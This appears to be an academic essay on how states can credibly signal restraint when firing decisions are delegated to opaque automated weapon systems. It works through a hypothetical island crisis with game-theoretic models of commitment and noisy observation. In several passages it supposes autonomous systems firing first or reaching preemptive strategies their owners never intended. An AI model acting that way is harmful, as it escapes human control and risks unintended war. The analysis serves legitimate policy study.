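# Credible Signaling of Restraint When Decisions Are Delegated to Opaque Automated Systems

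## Restraint, delegation and opacity in a crisis

A state signals restraint credibly when it convinces an adversary that it will not attack, although it could. States face this task in crises, when both sides have forces ready to fire and each wonders whether the other plans to fire first. Scholars of international relations have written about it since the 1960s, though far less than about how to make threats believable. When a state gives an automated system authority to fire, the adversary must judge how the system will behave as well as what the government wants.

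Suppose that two states, Suvia and Orland, dispute an island in the strait between them. An Orlandish patrol plane has gone down near the island for unknown reasons, and both governments have put their forces on alert. Suvia has authorized the automated system guarding its coast to shoot down aircraft and missiles and to fire back at the bases they came from. The Suvian government does not want a war and tells Orland over the hotline that it will not fire first. Orland's commanders have six hours to decide whether to believe this. Their missiles are exposed and within range of the Suvian batteries, and if an attack is coming, they would rather destroy those batteries first.

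Suvia is the sender, the state that wants its restraint to be believed, and Orland is the observer that must judge it. Restraint means not attacking or escalating although able to. Suvia's hotline message is an assurance, a promise not to harm the other side if it complies or holds back. Delegation means handing a decision to an agent that then acts without asking again, as Suvia did when it gave a machine, the coastal system, authority to fire. Opacity means that Orland cannot tell whether the system is on, what rule it is supposed to follow, or whether it will follow that rule.

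### Why a threat needs an assurance

Suvia has plenty of missiles, but threatening to use them is not enough to keep Orland quiet. The economist and strategist Schelling (1966) explained in *Arms and Influence* that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side also hears "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. In a crisis the effect is worse, since an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to do it sooner.

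Some invented numbers show how threats and assurances work together. Suppose Orland would lose 100 units if Suvia struck first, 40 if Orland struck first and absorbed Suvia's reply, and nothing if peace held. Orland then does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of a Suvian attack below 40 percent. If a threat of heavier retaliation raised the loss from striking first to 60, Orland would wait at any chance below 60 percent. An assurance lowers Orland's estimate of the chance of attack. If Orland is certain that the attack is coming, no threat will hold it back as long as it expects to lose less by striking first than by being struck.

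The steps that strengthen a threat tend to weaken the assurance, a problem Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the assurance dilemma. Suppose Orland thinks an attack is 50 percent likely, and Suvia moves up more missiles. The missiles raise the loss Orland would suffer by striking first to 60, but they also look like preparation for an attack and raise Orland's estimate to 70 percent, so the stronger threat achieves nothing. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, found a similar tradeoff in a survey experiment that put US citizens into a hypothetical confrontation with China. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while past restraint toward those who had complied made the assurances more believable. The respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, so the result is evidence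 of how people reason about power and promises, and only indirectly of what a cabinet would do.

Governments seem to neglect assurances. Pauly counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987, and cites tallies in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time. In the bargaining model from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017), however, threats are useful across a wide range of disputes, while assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them, as it would between Orland and Suvia.

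Schelling thought that deterrence, unlike a demand that the other side change course, provides assurance with little extra effort, because each day that one side stays back and the other holds its fire confirms the bargain. An automated system makes that record harder to interpret. A quiet month shows that the Suvian system held its fire under that month's conditions, but it reveals little about a threshold that would be crossed only during an alert.

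### Showing resolve and showing restraint

Most of the theory of crisis signaling concerns resolve, the willingness to fight, and it has long treated delegation as a way to show resolve. A government that might lose its nerve can hand the decision to someone who will not. Schelling read proposals of the early 1960s to give theater commanders peacetime authority over nuclear weapons partly as an attempt "to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy". In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". In a wargame that the research organization RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players similarly changed their robots' autonomy settings to show commitment.

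None of this is evidence that delegation can signal restraint. A machine that is certain to fire when Orland crosses a line makes Suvia's threat stronger, but Orland wants to know whether the machine will hold its fire when nobody has crossed the line. Giving up options could in principle signal restraint too. Schelling's commander burns the bridge behind him so that he cannot retreat, and a state could similarly install a system that cannot shoot first. But while everyone can see a burning bridge, Orland can see only that Suvia has given up some control. It cannot tell whether Suvia can no longer attack or can no longer stop an attack.

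Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can find a way to demonstrate it, but may ruin reassurance if the state cannot easily take back the delegated decision. Lonergan adds that the adversary's uncertainty about this could alone do the same damage. Speed has a similar effect, because a punishment that arrives too fast for anyone to halt is hard to make conditional on the other side's good behavior. In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and RAND judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. One exploratory game is weak evidence for a general claim, but its results are consistent with the theory.

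### What a signal can tell the observer

Game theorists call a player's hidden preference its type. Suvia may be restrained, meaning that it prefers peace to a successful first strike, or aggressive, meaning that it is waiting for a chance to strike. Orland cannot tell which. Suvia needs a credible commitment, a pledge about future conduct that the other side has reason to believe will be kept. In game theory, the reason is that keeping the pledge will still be in the sender's interest when the time comes.

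The hotline message fails this test. Suvia gives up nothing by sending it, and an aggressive Suvia would send it too, to keep Orland's missiles in the open a little longer. When all types send the same signal, the outcome is a pooling equilibrium, and the observer learns nothing. If Orland thought aggression 50 percent likely before the call, it still does afterwards, and with a threshold of 40 percent it strikes. In a separating equilibrium, the types send different signals, so Orland can tell which type it faces. That requires a signal involving a sacrifice that only the restrained type finds worth making.

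Real signals often fall between the two. If a restrained Suvia would always send some costly signal and an aggressive Suvia would send it half the time, seeing it lowers Orland's estimate that Suvia is aggressive from 50 percent to 33 percent, which is low enough for Orland to wait. An imperfect assurance can therefore work if it brings the observer's estimate below its threshold.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which a signal can be costly. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that there are four, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

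| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The bill depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost: building a base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: digging bomb shelters for civilians |
| The sender pays later | Installment cost: keeping that base running | Tying hands: a public vow to defend a town |

The base shows why the timing of payment matters. Quek puts the construction of nuclear storage at existing NATO airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of a single such base at roughly $260 million a year. The construction money is gone once the government has spent it, but the observer has to believe that the government will keep paying for upkeep. Bomb shelters are expensive today but lower the cost of a war, so a state that does fight gets part of its money back. The vow is free as long as the leader honors it, but voters punish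 a leader who breaks it. Many real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. Mobilizing troops costs money at once, improves the odds of winning, and embarrasses the government if it then sends the troops home.

All four examples show resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) reverses the scheme, so that tying hands penalizes attacking rather than backing down, and a reducible cost becomes something like a deposit that the sender recovers by holding back. These reversed signals may or may not persuade anyone. The paper also describes a stronger step, the foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action very hard or impossible instead of just penalizing it. For example, Suvia might ship its strike missiles to the far side of the country and leave only short-range interceptors on the coast.

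### How much the machine decides

"Automated" covers a range of arrangements. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) sets out the usual scale, from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target and orders each shot. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and fires while a supervisor watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine does both without supervision. One weapon can fit more than one of these categories. For example, the crew of a US Navy ship can set the Phalanx, a last-ditch missile defense, to engage incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship.

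The value of a veto depends on how much time there is to use it. If the Suvian system gives its supervisor four seconds, he is there mostly for show, and Orland gains little from hearing about him. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, dislikes terms like "human in the loop" and treats autonomy as a division of tasks between operator and computer that can change during a mission. A true statement to Orland about who makes the decisions may therefore become false within an hour.

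Official language does little to show an adversary who or what would fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A comparison of standards on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American requirement of human judgment alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government could meet any of these standards without removing that uncertainty.

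### What the observer cannot see

In the simplest kind of opacity, outsiders cannot tell whether the system is on. From across the strait, a battery in automatic mode looks the same as one waiting for an officer's order. Human chains of command are opaque in the same way. Governments do not usually announce that they have given a field commander authority to fire, so outsiders have to guess from hints, such as a high-ranking officer's arrival in Berlin or Saigon during a crisis (Schelling's example).

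Orland also does not know the rule the system follows. The system may fire only on missiles already in flight, or it may treat a radar lock or a formation of a certain size as an attack. Armies also keep their rules of engagement secret, so this is not new either, but Orland can at least guess what human officers will do by imagining itself in their place. That method works badly on software. Leys recalls that when DeepMind published games its Go program AlphaGo had played against itself, experts described the strategies as coming "from an alternate dimension".

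The system may also fail to follow its rule, or follow it to a result its owner never intended. People fail in this way too. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms of surrender with the 2,300 British defenders of Fort William Henry, but France's Native allies, who had counted on plunder as their pay, attacked the retreating column. Pauly uses the story as an example of a sincere promise from someone who had lost control of the punishment. An ordinary chain of command therefore has all three kinds of opacity, and it is fairer to compare the machine with human command, including its nervous captains and secret orders, than with a perfectly transparent system.

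Still, the machine makes this last doubt harder to remove. Suvia could tell Orland which mode its batteries are in and what would trigger them, but it cannot disclose behavior it does not foresee. Leys argues that a state may be unable to predict with certainty when its own autonomous weapons would fire the first shot, either because of a glitch or because the software arrives at a preemptive strategy that no commander foresaw. Lonergan makes a related point about generative models, whose own engineers struggle to trace how they reached an output. Designers cannot just make the system fully predictable because, as Leys notes, a more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable one. The same software may also run in every battery, so unforeseen behavior could affect all of them, whereas a rash captain commands only one.

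In the invented numbers, this doubt can undo a good signal. Suvia's costly signal had lowered the chance that its government was aggressive to one in three, below Orland's threshold of 40 percent. Suppose Orland now suspects that the system might fire on its own even under a restrained government. If it puts that risk at one in ten, the total chance of attack is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10), or 40 percent, which is exactly the threshold. If it puts the risk any higher, Orland strikes, even though its opinion of the Suvian government has not changed.

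With an hour left, Orland's commanders have only the hotline message and some satellite pictures of the batteries. To stand down, they would have to think it likely enough that Suvia's leaders want peace, that the system is in the mode Suvia reports, that its rule does not count a routine tanker flight as an attack, that the software will apply the rule properly on a night unlike any in its tests, and that someone in Suvia can still switch it off. They would also have to trust that Suvia has no second, undisclosed system, which even a perfect inspection of the first could not establish. All of this might be true without Orland having any way to know it. What would an observer in Orland's position have to see, and what would it have to infer from that, before standing down?

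## Models of delegation when the instructions cannot be seen

Economists have studied a version of Orland's problem for decades, though usually with firms rather than missile batteries. A company owner hires a manager, and a competitor knows that the manager is in charge but has never read the manager's contract. Orland likewise knows that a machine controls the Suvian coast but has never read its rules. In both cases someone hopes that an instruction will influence a rival who cannot see it. In the simplest models it does not, and much of the later work concerns how little has to change before it does.

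### Throwing away the steering wheel

In a story usually credited to Schelling, two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves loses. One pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window, so the other driver has to swerve. A government that delegates a decision and cannot take it back has made the same kind of commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from Schelling's work the requirements that the commitment be irreversible and that the rival reliably learn of it. If the other driver doesn't know the wheel is gone, throwing it out only makes a crash more likely.

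Suvia needs to do the reverse of this trick and lock its steering wheel so that its car must swerve off the road, but Orland cannot see the lock.

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) studied players who send delegates to play a game for them under contracts that are common knowledge, meaning that all the players know them and know that the others do too. They proved that every Pareto optimal outcome of the original game, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, can become the only equilibrium of the game between delegates. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player would gain by departing alone.

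Suvia might, for example, hand its batteries to a contractor who forfeits his fee if they ever fire first, and let Orland read the contract. Orland would then need to trust only that the contractor wants to keep his fee. Programs that can read each other's code would take this idea further. However, the theorem does not favor fair bargains, because a settlement that suits Suvia far better than Orland can also be Pareto optimal. Readable contracts could help to lock in such an unequal settlement too.

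### Secret contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that outsiders cannot read still commit anyone. He concluded that such contracts do not change the equilibrium outcomes when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and when the agent shares his employer's preferences over income and effort.

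When a contract is secret, the employer can change it without the other side knowing. If Orland believed that the contractor had orders never to fire first, it would pull its missiles back. Suvia could then gain by secretly giving the contractor more aggressive orders. Orland can foresee this, so it does not believe the orders are peaceful, and Suvia is no better off than if it had kept control of the batteries itself.

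Katz thought that his two conditions would typically fail in practice. When they fail, an employer may write clauses purely to motivate the agent or share risk with him, and those clauses may commit the agent as a side effect. Something similar could happen with weapons. Suppose the Suvian air force is afraid of shooting down its own planes, so it requires two radars to confirm a target before a battery fires. The rule also makes a surprise attack slower. Orland cannot read the rule, but its own air force has the same fear, so it can guess that such a rule exists. Orland can more easily believe in a limit that Suvia would want anyway than in one that Suvia would adopt only to impress Orland.

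*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which a player gains from delegating even though the other players can't observe the delegation and the player could have acted for himself. Whether he gains depends on how likely the others are to find out, whether the players meet repeatedly, and whether the delegate receives instructions or incentives. A battery with a fixed firing rule resembles a delegate with instructions, while software trained to score well on some measure is closer to a delegate with incentives. As for repetition, the two coasts face each other every day but may have only one crisis like this.

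### Restrained or Unrestrained

The game below shows how much Suvia gains if Orland can see its automated system. Suvia installs either a Restrained system, which cannot fire first, or an Unrestrained one, which can. Orland then stands down or mobilizes. Each cell lists Suvia's payoff first and Orland's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Orland stands down | Orland mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
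| **Suvia installs Restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Suvia installs Unrestrained** | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suvia's best outcome is to keep the option of firing first while Orland stands down. Its worst is to give up that option and then face a mobilized Orland. Orland wants to stand down against a Restrained system and mobilize against an Unrestrained one.

If Orland sees the system perfectly, Suvia chooses restraint because it earns 3 instead of 1. If Orland sees nothing, the Unrestrained system earns Suvia one unit more whatever Orland does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Orland knows this and mobilizes. Suvia ends up with 1 and Orland with 2, although both could have had 3. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) warn in *Position* of the same kind of result among AI agents, whose owners can each choose a design that serves their own interests and together make everyone worse off.

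Real intelligence falls between perfect observation and none. Suppose Orland receives a report on which system Suvia has installed, and the report is wrong with probability e, called the observation noise. One would expect a report that is right 99 times out of 100 to be almost as good as perfect observation.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that commitment may have no value when the other player's observation of it is occasionally wrong. The result concerns pure strategies, in which players leave no part of their plans to chance. Suppose Orland is certain that Suvia has installed the Restrained system. Orland must then treat any report of an Unrestrained system as one of the rare errors, so it stands down regardless of the report. But Suvia can then install the Unrestrained system and collect 4, so certain restraint is not an equilibrium.

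In one equilibrium, Suvia always leaves the system Unrestrained. Orland is sure of this, so it dismisses any reassuring report and mobilizes, and restraining the system would only lower Suvia's payoff from 1 to 0. This is the only pure-strategy equilibrium for any error rate above zero, even one in a million, and below one half, where the report would be no better than a coin toss.

### Commitment with some doubt left in it

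The result depends on Orland being completely certain before it opens the report. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that players need not use pure strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose some actions at random, and that its outcome approaches the full-commitment outcome as the noise becomes small.

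We can find this equilibrium in the Suvian game by starting with Orland's choice. If Orland thinks the system is Restrained with probability q, standing down earns Orland 3q and mobilizing earns it q + 2(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 1/2, so Orland stands down when it thinks the system is more likely than not to be Restrained.

Now suppose Suvia restrains with probability 1 − e. An alarming report could be a false alarm about a Restrained system, which has probability (1 − e) × e, or a true alarm about an Unrestrained one, which has probability e × (1 − e). These probabilities are equal, so after an alarming report Orland believes there is exactly a 50 percent chance that the system is Unrestrained, and it is willing to mobilize after some of these reports and ignore others. Orland stands down after a reassuring report.

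Suvia must also be willing to mix, so its two systems must give it the same expected payoff. Let m be the chance that Orland mobilizes after an alarming report. Restraint lowers Suvia's payoff by one unit, as before, but it cuts the chance of an alarming report from 1 − e to e, and so cuts the chance of mobilization by (1 − 2e)m. Each avoided mobilization raises Suvia's payoff by 3 units. The gain equals the loss when 3(1 − 2e)m = 1, or m = 1/(3(1 − 2e)).

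With an error rate of 10 percent, Suvia restrains 90 percent of the time and Orland mobilizes after about 42 percent of alarming reports. Suvia earns 2.875 on average, nearly the 3 it would earn under perfect observation. For an error rate e, Suvia's average payoff is 3 − e/(1 − 2e).

Since m is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the error rate must be at most 1/3. At higher error rates, Suvia loses more from restraint than it gains, even if Orland mobilizes after every alarming report. Suvia then always installs the Unrestrained system, Orland always mobilizes, and the ability to commit provides no benefit.

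A worse mixed equilibrium also exists below 1/3. Suvia restrains only with probability e, and Orland mobilizes after every alarming report and many reassuring ones. At 10 percent noise, Suvia's payoff is 1.125, barely more than it gets without commitment.

| Error rate | How often Suvia restrains (better mixed equilibrium) | Orland mobilizes after an alarming report | Suvia's payoff (better mixed equilibrium) | Suvia's payoff (worse mixed equilibrium) |
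|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 34% | 2.990 | 1.010 |
| 10% | 90% | 42% | 2.875 | 1.125 |
| 20% | 80% | 56% | 2.667 | 1.333 |
| 30% | 70% | 83% | 2.250 | 1.750 |
| 40% | never | always | 1 (no mixed equilibrium) | none |

In the better equilibrium, Suvia's payoff falls slowly to 2 as the error rate approaches 1/3 and then drops to 1. Orland's intelligence service could therefore get slightly worse year after year with little effect, until one more small loss of accuracy ended the arrangement.

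It is hard to say which equilibrium two governments would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria selects the good one. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the encouraging part of the result to games with many players. Except in special cases, when observation is slightly noisy, there is still an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation.

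Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less optimistic. They studied populations of players who learn or imitate over time and found that only one of the processes they analyzed, in which players continuously move toward their best response, always led to the commitment outcome. The others could all end with no commitment, and in typical cases they did so even when the noise was tiny. A player who alone departs from the no-commitment equilibrium does worse, whereas players in the mixed equilibrium are indifferent between their options and have little reason to keep playing the same way. Laboratory subjects, however, have mostly ignored small amounts of noise and played close to the commitment outcome.

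### Why a little distrust helps

The mixed equilibrium looks like a mathematical curiosity, because cabinets do not make air defense decisions at random. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a more natural interpretation. When the observer can ignore what it sees, the sender can gain from commitment only if the information is useful to the observer. It is not useful in Bagwell's model, where the observer is already certain what the sender has done. A real observer is never that certain about another government's preferences or judgment, so it reads its reports, and the sender has a reason to make those reports favorable.

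The Suvian game shows how little uncertainty this takes. Suppose that 20 percent of governments would always install the Restrained system, perhaps on principle, and 20 percent would always install the Unrestrained one. The other 60 percent choose based on the payoffs in the table. Orland does not know which kind of government it faces, and its reports are wrong 10 percent of the time.

Whatever the calculating governments do, the chance of a Restrained system lies between 20 and 80 percent. At 80 percent, an alarming report lowers Orland's estimate of that chance to about 31 percent, and Orland mobilizes. At 20 percent, a reassuring report raises the estimate to about 69 percent, and Orland stands down. Orland therefore always acts on its reports. A calculating government earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by restraining and (0.1 × 4) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.3 otherwise, so it restrains. Nobody has to randomize,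 and the no-commitment equilibrium disappears.

This works as long as the error rate is below 1/3 and smaller than each of the two stubborn groups' share of governments. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a related result by Giovanni Maggi, who gave the sender private information and found that, with small noise, commitment was again possible in pure strategies, except where different types of sender might still behave alike. It helps Suvia that Orland does not fully trust it. If Orland were certain of Suvia's good intentions, it would stop reading the reports, and Suvia would lose its incentive to stay honest.

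The example assumes that both sides understand the noise, which is optimistic when decisions are delegated to a machine. Orland may have a fair idea of how often its satellites confuse two models of launcher. It is much harder to estimate how often an inspector of unfamiliar software would mistake an Unrestrained system for a Restrained one, and the bargain above depends on whether that rate is above or below 1/3.

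### When looking costs something

Intelligence can also be accurate but require a small sacrifice. Suppose Orland can learn exactly which system Suvia has installed by risking a drone. If Orland is already certain that Suvia restrains, it will not take that risk. Suvia then has no reason to restrain, so once again certain restraint is not an equilibrium.

With only two systems to choose from, a mixed equilibrium solves this problem and preserves the full value of Suvia's commitment. If looking reduces Orland's payoff by 0.1, Suvia chooses restraint 95 percent of the time, and Orland looks one time in three and otherwise stands down without looking. If Suvia installed the Unrestrained system, it would get 1 when Orland looked and 4 when it did not, for an average of 3, the same as it gets from restraint.

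Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that this escape is unavailable in many standard games, including ones where firms choose a quantity or a price from a continuous range. However small the cost of looking, payoffs in those games are the same as if the observer could not look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the difference to the continuous range, which under certain conditions leaves no mixed equilibrium. If this carries over to weapons, Suvia could commit more effectively with a system it can only switch between two modes than with one whose firing threshold is finely adjustable.

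Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes but make the more damaging ones less often. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, showed that commitment can also regain its value in contests, where rivals exert effort to win a prize, if the observer can choose how precise an observation to pay for. In Morgan and Várdy's version, the observer either pays for a perfect view or sees nothing. An intelligence agency is closer to Pelosse's observer, since it can nearly always spend slightly more to reduce its uncertainty slightly.

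Observation can encourage restraint even when it is infrequent, provided it is accurate. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer discuss models in which the observer sees the sender's choice perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing, and the sender does not know which has happened. In the Suvian game, restraint still lowers Suvia's payoff by 1 and still prevents a loss of 3 whenever Orland sees the system accurately. If that happens more than one time in three, Suvia does better by showing restraint, whatever Orland does when it sees nothing.

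An inspection that produces no result half the time but is never wrong when it does produce one would therefore secure full restraint and leave no bad equilibrium. A daily report that is 99 percent accurate cannot guarantee this. However, it is hard for an inspection of software to be never wrong, because an inspector may correctly identify the program in a Suvian battery at noon and Suvia may load another that evening.

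### An agent who knows more than the government

So far the delegate has only carried out the sender's choice. But a government also delegates to people and machines because they have information it lacks. The Suvian system receives the radar picture before any minister does, and it may weigh the dangers differently than the ministers would.

*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina 2021) models this situation in diplomacy. A head of state negotiates with a foreign power that makes all the offers. In each round, she either negotiates herself or sends a diplomat. Only the diplomat knows what the agreement would cost to carry out. He is also biased, because he gets credit only for deals he closes himself and the costs that matter to him differ slightly from those that matter to her.

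If either the leader or the diplomat handled the talks alone, agreement would be immediate. The foreign power would take the whole gain if the leader acted alone, since in that version of the model it knows her costs and can offer her the bare minimum. A diplomat acting alone would get the whole gain, because his private knowledge leads the foreign power to concede immediately. When the leader can switch between negotiating herself and delegating to the diplomat, agreement may still be immediate, but in some equilibria the talks drag on.

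In these slower equilibria, the foreign power may open with an offer that the diplomat accepts if the costs are low. If he refuses, it raises its offers gradually, while the leader takes over the talks at unpredictable moments. When she does, she and the foreign power reach a deal immediately. The foreign power can therefore be patient with the diplomat, since it may soon be dealing with the leader. Kosterina attributes the delay to this threat of bypassing the diplomat and to a conflict of interest in which the leader is keener than the diplomat to agree at some costs and less keen at others.

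The leader benefits from using the diplomat at the beginning of the talks, but not once they have dragged on. The diplomat settles for less than she would, but he accepts only when the costs are low enough, whereas she would have to agree without knowing them. She would do better if she could commit to leaving the negotiation to him for good, but she cannot.

Kosterina sees this pattern in the talks over Iran's nuclear program. The talks made little progress while the negotiators' views were close to the Supreme Leader's, and they produced the 2015 agreement after Hassan Rouhani, a less extreme president, took charge of them. The history fits the model, but Kosterina uses it only as an illustration, and many other things changed in those years.

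The model is about the terms of a deal, so it applies to an armed standoff only by analogy, but it complicates Lonergan's argument that a state may ruin its reassurance if it cannot easily reverse a delegated decision. An override lets Suvia's ministers stop a machine that is about to fire, but it also gives Orland a reason to ignore what the machine does and wait for the ministers. That could take hours that neither side has.

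### Hidden threats and hidden promises

Katz's argument seems to apply to both threats and promises, since Suvia could secretly rewrite either. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a hidden threat still works. One player proposes how to split $6 with another. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer does the reverse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who acts for himself will accept the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes it.

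The responder can instead pay a small fee to hire a delegate. A tough contract pays her for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and a weak contract pays her for accepting either. The proposer can see that there is a delegate but cannot read her contract. He might reason that the responder would not pay a delegate to accept a dollar the responder could have accepted himself, so the contract is probably tough. He would then make the high offer.

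Game theorists call this forward induction, in which the observer infers a hidden choice from the purpose a visible choice must have had. The game also has equilibria in which the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume any delegate was weak. Koçkesen and Ok consider that assumption unreasonable. They show that once they restrict such beliefs, delegation follows in a broad class of games as long as its cost is low enough.

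Orland can apply the same reasoning to the Suvian batteries. It sees that Suvia has paid for an automated system and wonders what Suvia hoped to gain. In the payoff table, the Unrestrained version earns Suvia more whether Orland stands down or mobilizes. So the inference that made the delegate's threat believable gives Orland no reason to believe the batteries are restrained and some reason to doubt it.

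When a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but a promise of restraint has to be kept for as long as the other side relies on it. Once the responder has received the high offer, tough and weak delegates both accept it, so the responder would gain nothing by having secretly written the weaker contract. In contrast, once Orland has stood down, Suvia earns 3 with a Restrained system and 4 with an Unrestrained one, so Suvia has the best opportunity to cheat when Orland trusts it.

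Hidden threats also have weaknesses. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the tough contract costs no more than the weak one. But a machine that retaliates automatically may be more dangerous to own than one that does not, since it could go off by accident. A government might then announce the machine and secretly leave it switched off, and an adversary who suspected this would discount the threat. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract after the game begins. A human delegate can refuse to change her contract, but a government can update its software without anyone's consent.

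Hidden instructions are also less of an obstacle to restraint for some governments than for others. In the table, Suvia is tempted to cheat because catching Orland off guard is worth 4 to it, while mutual restraint is worth 3. If a surprise were worth only 2, Suvia would have no reason to cheat if Orland stood down, and mutual restraint could be an equilibrium even if Orland never saw the system. Suvia would still have to convince Orland that it had these preferences, and it would need a signal that a government preferring surprise would not be willing to send.

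## Models of signals that promise restraint

Most formal models of costly signals describe governments that want to look willing to fight. Some of these models also work in reverse, for a government like Suvia's that wants to look unwilling. The signal then usually changes what an aggressive government would do, but leaves the observer as unsure as before about what kind of government it faces.

### How costly signals show resolve

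In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders who sink costs or tie their hands to show resolve never bluff in equilibrium. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

A classroom example in Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) shows how a sunk cost can reveal resolve. A challenger can escalate a dispute or leave it alone, which is worth 0. Winning is worth 10 and giving in is worth −10. Only a tough challenger would fight if the defender resisted. Suppose mobilizing lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. Even a certain victory would leave the weak challenger with 10 − 11 = −1, so it does not mobilize. A defender who sees troops mobilizing therefore knows that the challenger is tough, and gives in.

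If mobilizing lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, the challenger sometimes bluffs. But the defender then resists 15 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when mobilizing doesn't lower payoffs, so war is still less likely.

A public vow can change what the challenger does, whereas the sunk cost revealed what it already wanted to do. The weak challenger in this example would lose 12 by fighting a weak defender and 10 by giving in, so it gives in. If it would lose another 6 by breaking a vow to stand firm, giving in would bring its loss to 16, so it fights. Mobilizing troops both reveals what the challenger wants to do and changes what it will do, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) found that this makes bluffing possible again.

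### The model in reverse

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to a state that wants to show restraint. The state they consider is a future United States whose powerful AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival might start a war to prevent it. Their model contains no automated system that decides whether to fire, and its crisis unfolds over years, so it applies to Orland's six hours only by extension.

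To put the model in Suvian terms, suppose Suvia is developing a weapon that could destroy Orland's forces before they could respond. The game has three stages:

1. Chance makes the Suvian government restrained or aggressive. Orland knows the odds but not the result. Suvia then chooses a signal of size m.
2. Orland sees the signal and either attacks before the weapon is ready or waits.
3. If Orland has waited, Suvia completes the weapon and decides whether to use it.

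Each side loses c in an early war. If Suvia uses the weapon, Orland loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive Suvia gains V_D by using it, while a restrained Suvia gains nothing. The payoffs below are for a signal that ties Suvia's hands, such as a vow that Suvia would lose m by breaking.

| | Restrained Suvia | Aggressive Suvia | Orland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orland attacks early | −c | −c | −c |
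| Suvia uses the weapon | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| Suvia holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let c be 10, V_D 50 and V_B 200, and suppose both types of government make a vow with a penalty of 60 for breaking it. An aggressive Suvia would get 50 − 60 = −10 if it used the weapon and 0 if it did not, so it holds back and Orland can wait. Neither type wants to skip the vow, because Orland would take silence as a sign of aggression and attack.

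This is a pooling equilibrium, like the one the hotline message produced. The vow does not change Orland's opinion of Suvia either, but unlike the message, it changes Suvia's incentives by making the weapon unprofitable for both types. Patell and Guest show that this equilibrium exists only if m is at least V_D, so a penalty of 40 for breaking the vow would not be enough.

### Why spending money does not help

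Suppose Suvia instead tries to show good faith with a sunk cost, perhaps by paying for a lavish peace conference. Patell and Guest prove that no such payment can separate the two types. The proof only requires asking how much each type would pay to avoid an early war:

1. A restrained Suvia that pays m and avoids war ends up with −m. Without the payment it suffers the war and ends up with −c. It will therefore pay at most c, or 10 in the example.
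2. An aggressive Suvia that pays m avoids the war and then uses the weapon, ending up with V_D − m. Without the payment it also ends up with −c. It will therefore pay up to V_D + c, or 60.
3. Any payment that a restrained Suvia would make is one that an aggressive Suvia would make too, so Orland learns nothing from seeing it.

The aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted, so it will spend more than the honest one to signal restraint. Installment costs fail for the same reason. If Suvia commits to holding a peace conference every year, both types of government would pay for it whether or not Suvia later attacks.

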